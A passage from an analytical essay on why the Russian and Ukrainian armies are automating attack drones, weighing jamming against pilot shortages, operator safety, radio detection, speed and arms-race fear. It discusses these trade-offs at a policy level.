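| Links that fail before designation | Only where terrain or distance is the cause | No |
| Too few skilled pilots | Yes | Partly |
| Danger to pilots | Yes | Partly |
| Avoiding detection by radio | Yes | Only after lock-on |
| Reacting faster than a person can | Yes | For steering, but not for choosing |
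| Using fewer drones for each hit | Yes, because pilots still miss | Often |
| One operator running many drones | Yes | Partly |

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers may matter as much as jamming. Russia has far more soldiers, and CSIS describes removing Ukrainian soldiers from direct combat as "an existential necessity" for Ukraine's armed forces. Autonomous functions also cut the training a new operator needs from about five weeks, the length of the standard FPV course, to between 30 minutes and a day.

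Militaries can replace soldiers with machines without letting the machines choose targets. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled all of these machines remotely, so the attack still needed enough operators to run them.

Walrus pointed out that a single operator could direct strikes on several targets at once if the drones were autonomous. Lawfare reports that the Ukrainian company Swarmer claims AI can manage hundreds of drones, far more than human pilots could. Most of the labor saved comes from automating the flying. Russia reportedly launches about 10,000 FPV drones a day. If each one took a pilot 15 minutes, the flights would fill about 310 eight-hour shifts. If software did the flying and a person spent one minute choosing each target, the work would fill about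 21 shifts. The real saving would be smaller, because finding a target often takes longer than a minute and the people would have to be available at the right moments. But an army short of pilots could automate most of their work and still have people choose the targets, as long as a communications link works when they need to choose.

Drone operators are also targets. Euromaidan Press reports that Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority. Longer flights would let operators work further from the front, but they would also lengthen the radio link. Efforts to protect operators can therefore make drones easier to jam.

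Drones that don't transmit are harder to detect. Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia's AI-equipped Molniyas may get past the usual early-warning systems. Three days later, one killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Beskrestnov has also said that AI can make attack drones less visible to Ukrainian electronic intelligence. The drones found in Zaporizhzhia had no operator link for jamming to cut. Their designers may have left it out to avoid jamming, detection or both, but it isn't possible to tell which from the wreckage.

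Speed is the oldest of these motives. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends American warships, has been in service since 1980. Its operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode if more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can handle. The operator is on the same ship, so the reason for the automatic mode is not that an enemy might jam a long radio link.

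Companies often combine these motives when they promote autonomy. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, told WhoWhatWhy that only about 10 percent of human-controlled attack drones hit their targets, largely because of human error and jamming. Software that raised the rate would address both problems, so only part of the improvement would show what jamming requires. Faulty parts, bad weather and darkness also stopped Jajcay's drones, and letting the drones choose their targets would not have fixed any of these problems.

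### Does fear of the other side add pressure?

People close to the war often describe the contest over weapon autonomy as a race. In 2023, a Ukrainian drone pilot with the call sign Lexus compared it to the Cold War nuclear arms race, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*. Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has said that Ukraine must win the race by 2027. Mykhailo Fedorov, while he was still defence minister, called autonomous weapons the new nuclear weapons and said that countries with them would be protected, according to the Bulgarian outlet Dnes.bg's summary of a New York Times profile.

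The nuclear comparison is weak on deterrence. Nuclear weapons deter an attack because even a few that survive can destroy cities in return. A drone that can find a truck without its operator is useful, but it poses no comparable threat. Its advantage may also be brief, because the parts are easy to get. Nvidia doesn't sell in Russia the small computer found in the Russian drones, but buyers can get it through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

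An opponent's autonomous drones create a direct need for some kinds of automation. Jamming operator links can't stop a drone that doesn't have one, so defenders need more ways to shoot it down, and they may have little time if many arrive together. This is a good reason to automate interceptor drones and guns, but a much weaker one for letting attack drones search roads for trucks, which wouldn't stop the incoming drones.

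Fear that its opponent will adopt autonomous search could still push an army to do the same. In the front-line example, an army that adopts it alone gains six hits per 100 sorties. If both armies adopt it, each gains six hits but also suffers six more, so the advantage roughly cancels out, while the four wrong strikes remain. An army that cares only about its own hits will adopt autonomous search whatever its opponent does, so fear doesn't affect its decision. Fear matters for an army that would rather hold back but doesn't want to be the only one doing so. Reliable evidence of the opponent's restraint could persuade such an army to wait, but that evidence is hard to get because target lock and target selection can use the same hardware.

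Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Fedorov disclosed Ukraine's own tests in Crimea that July. Both armies had been developing autonomous functions for years and both were suffering from jamming, so the dates don't show that one programme caused the other. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will lead militaries to abandon human targeting completely. These incentives are real, but many would exist without jamming, so better radio links wouldn't remove them.
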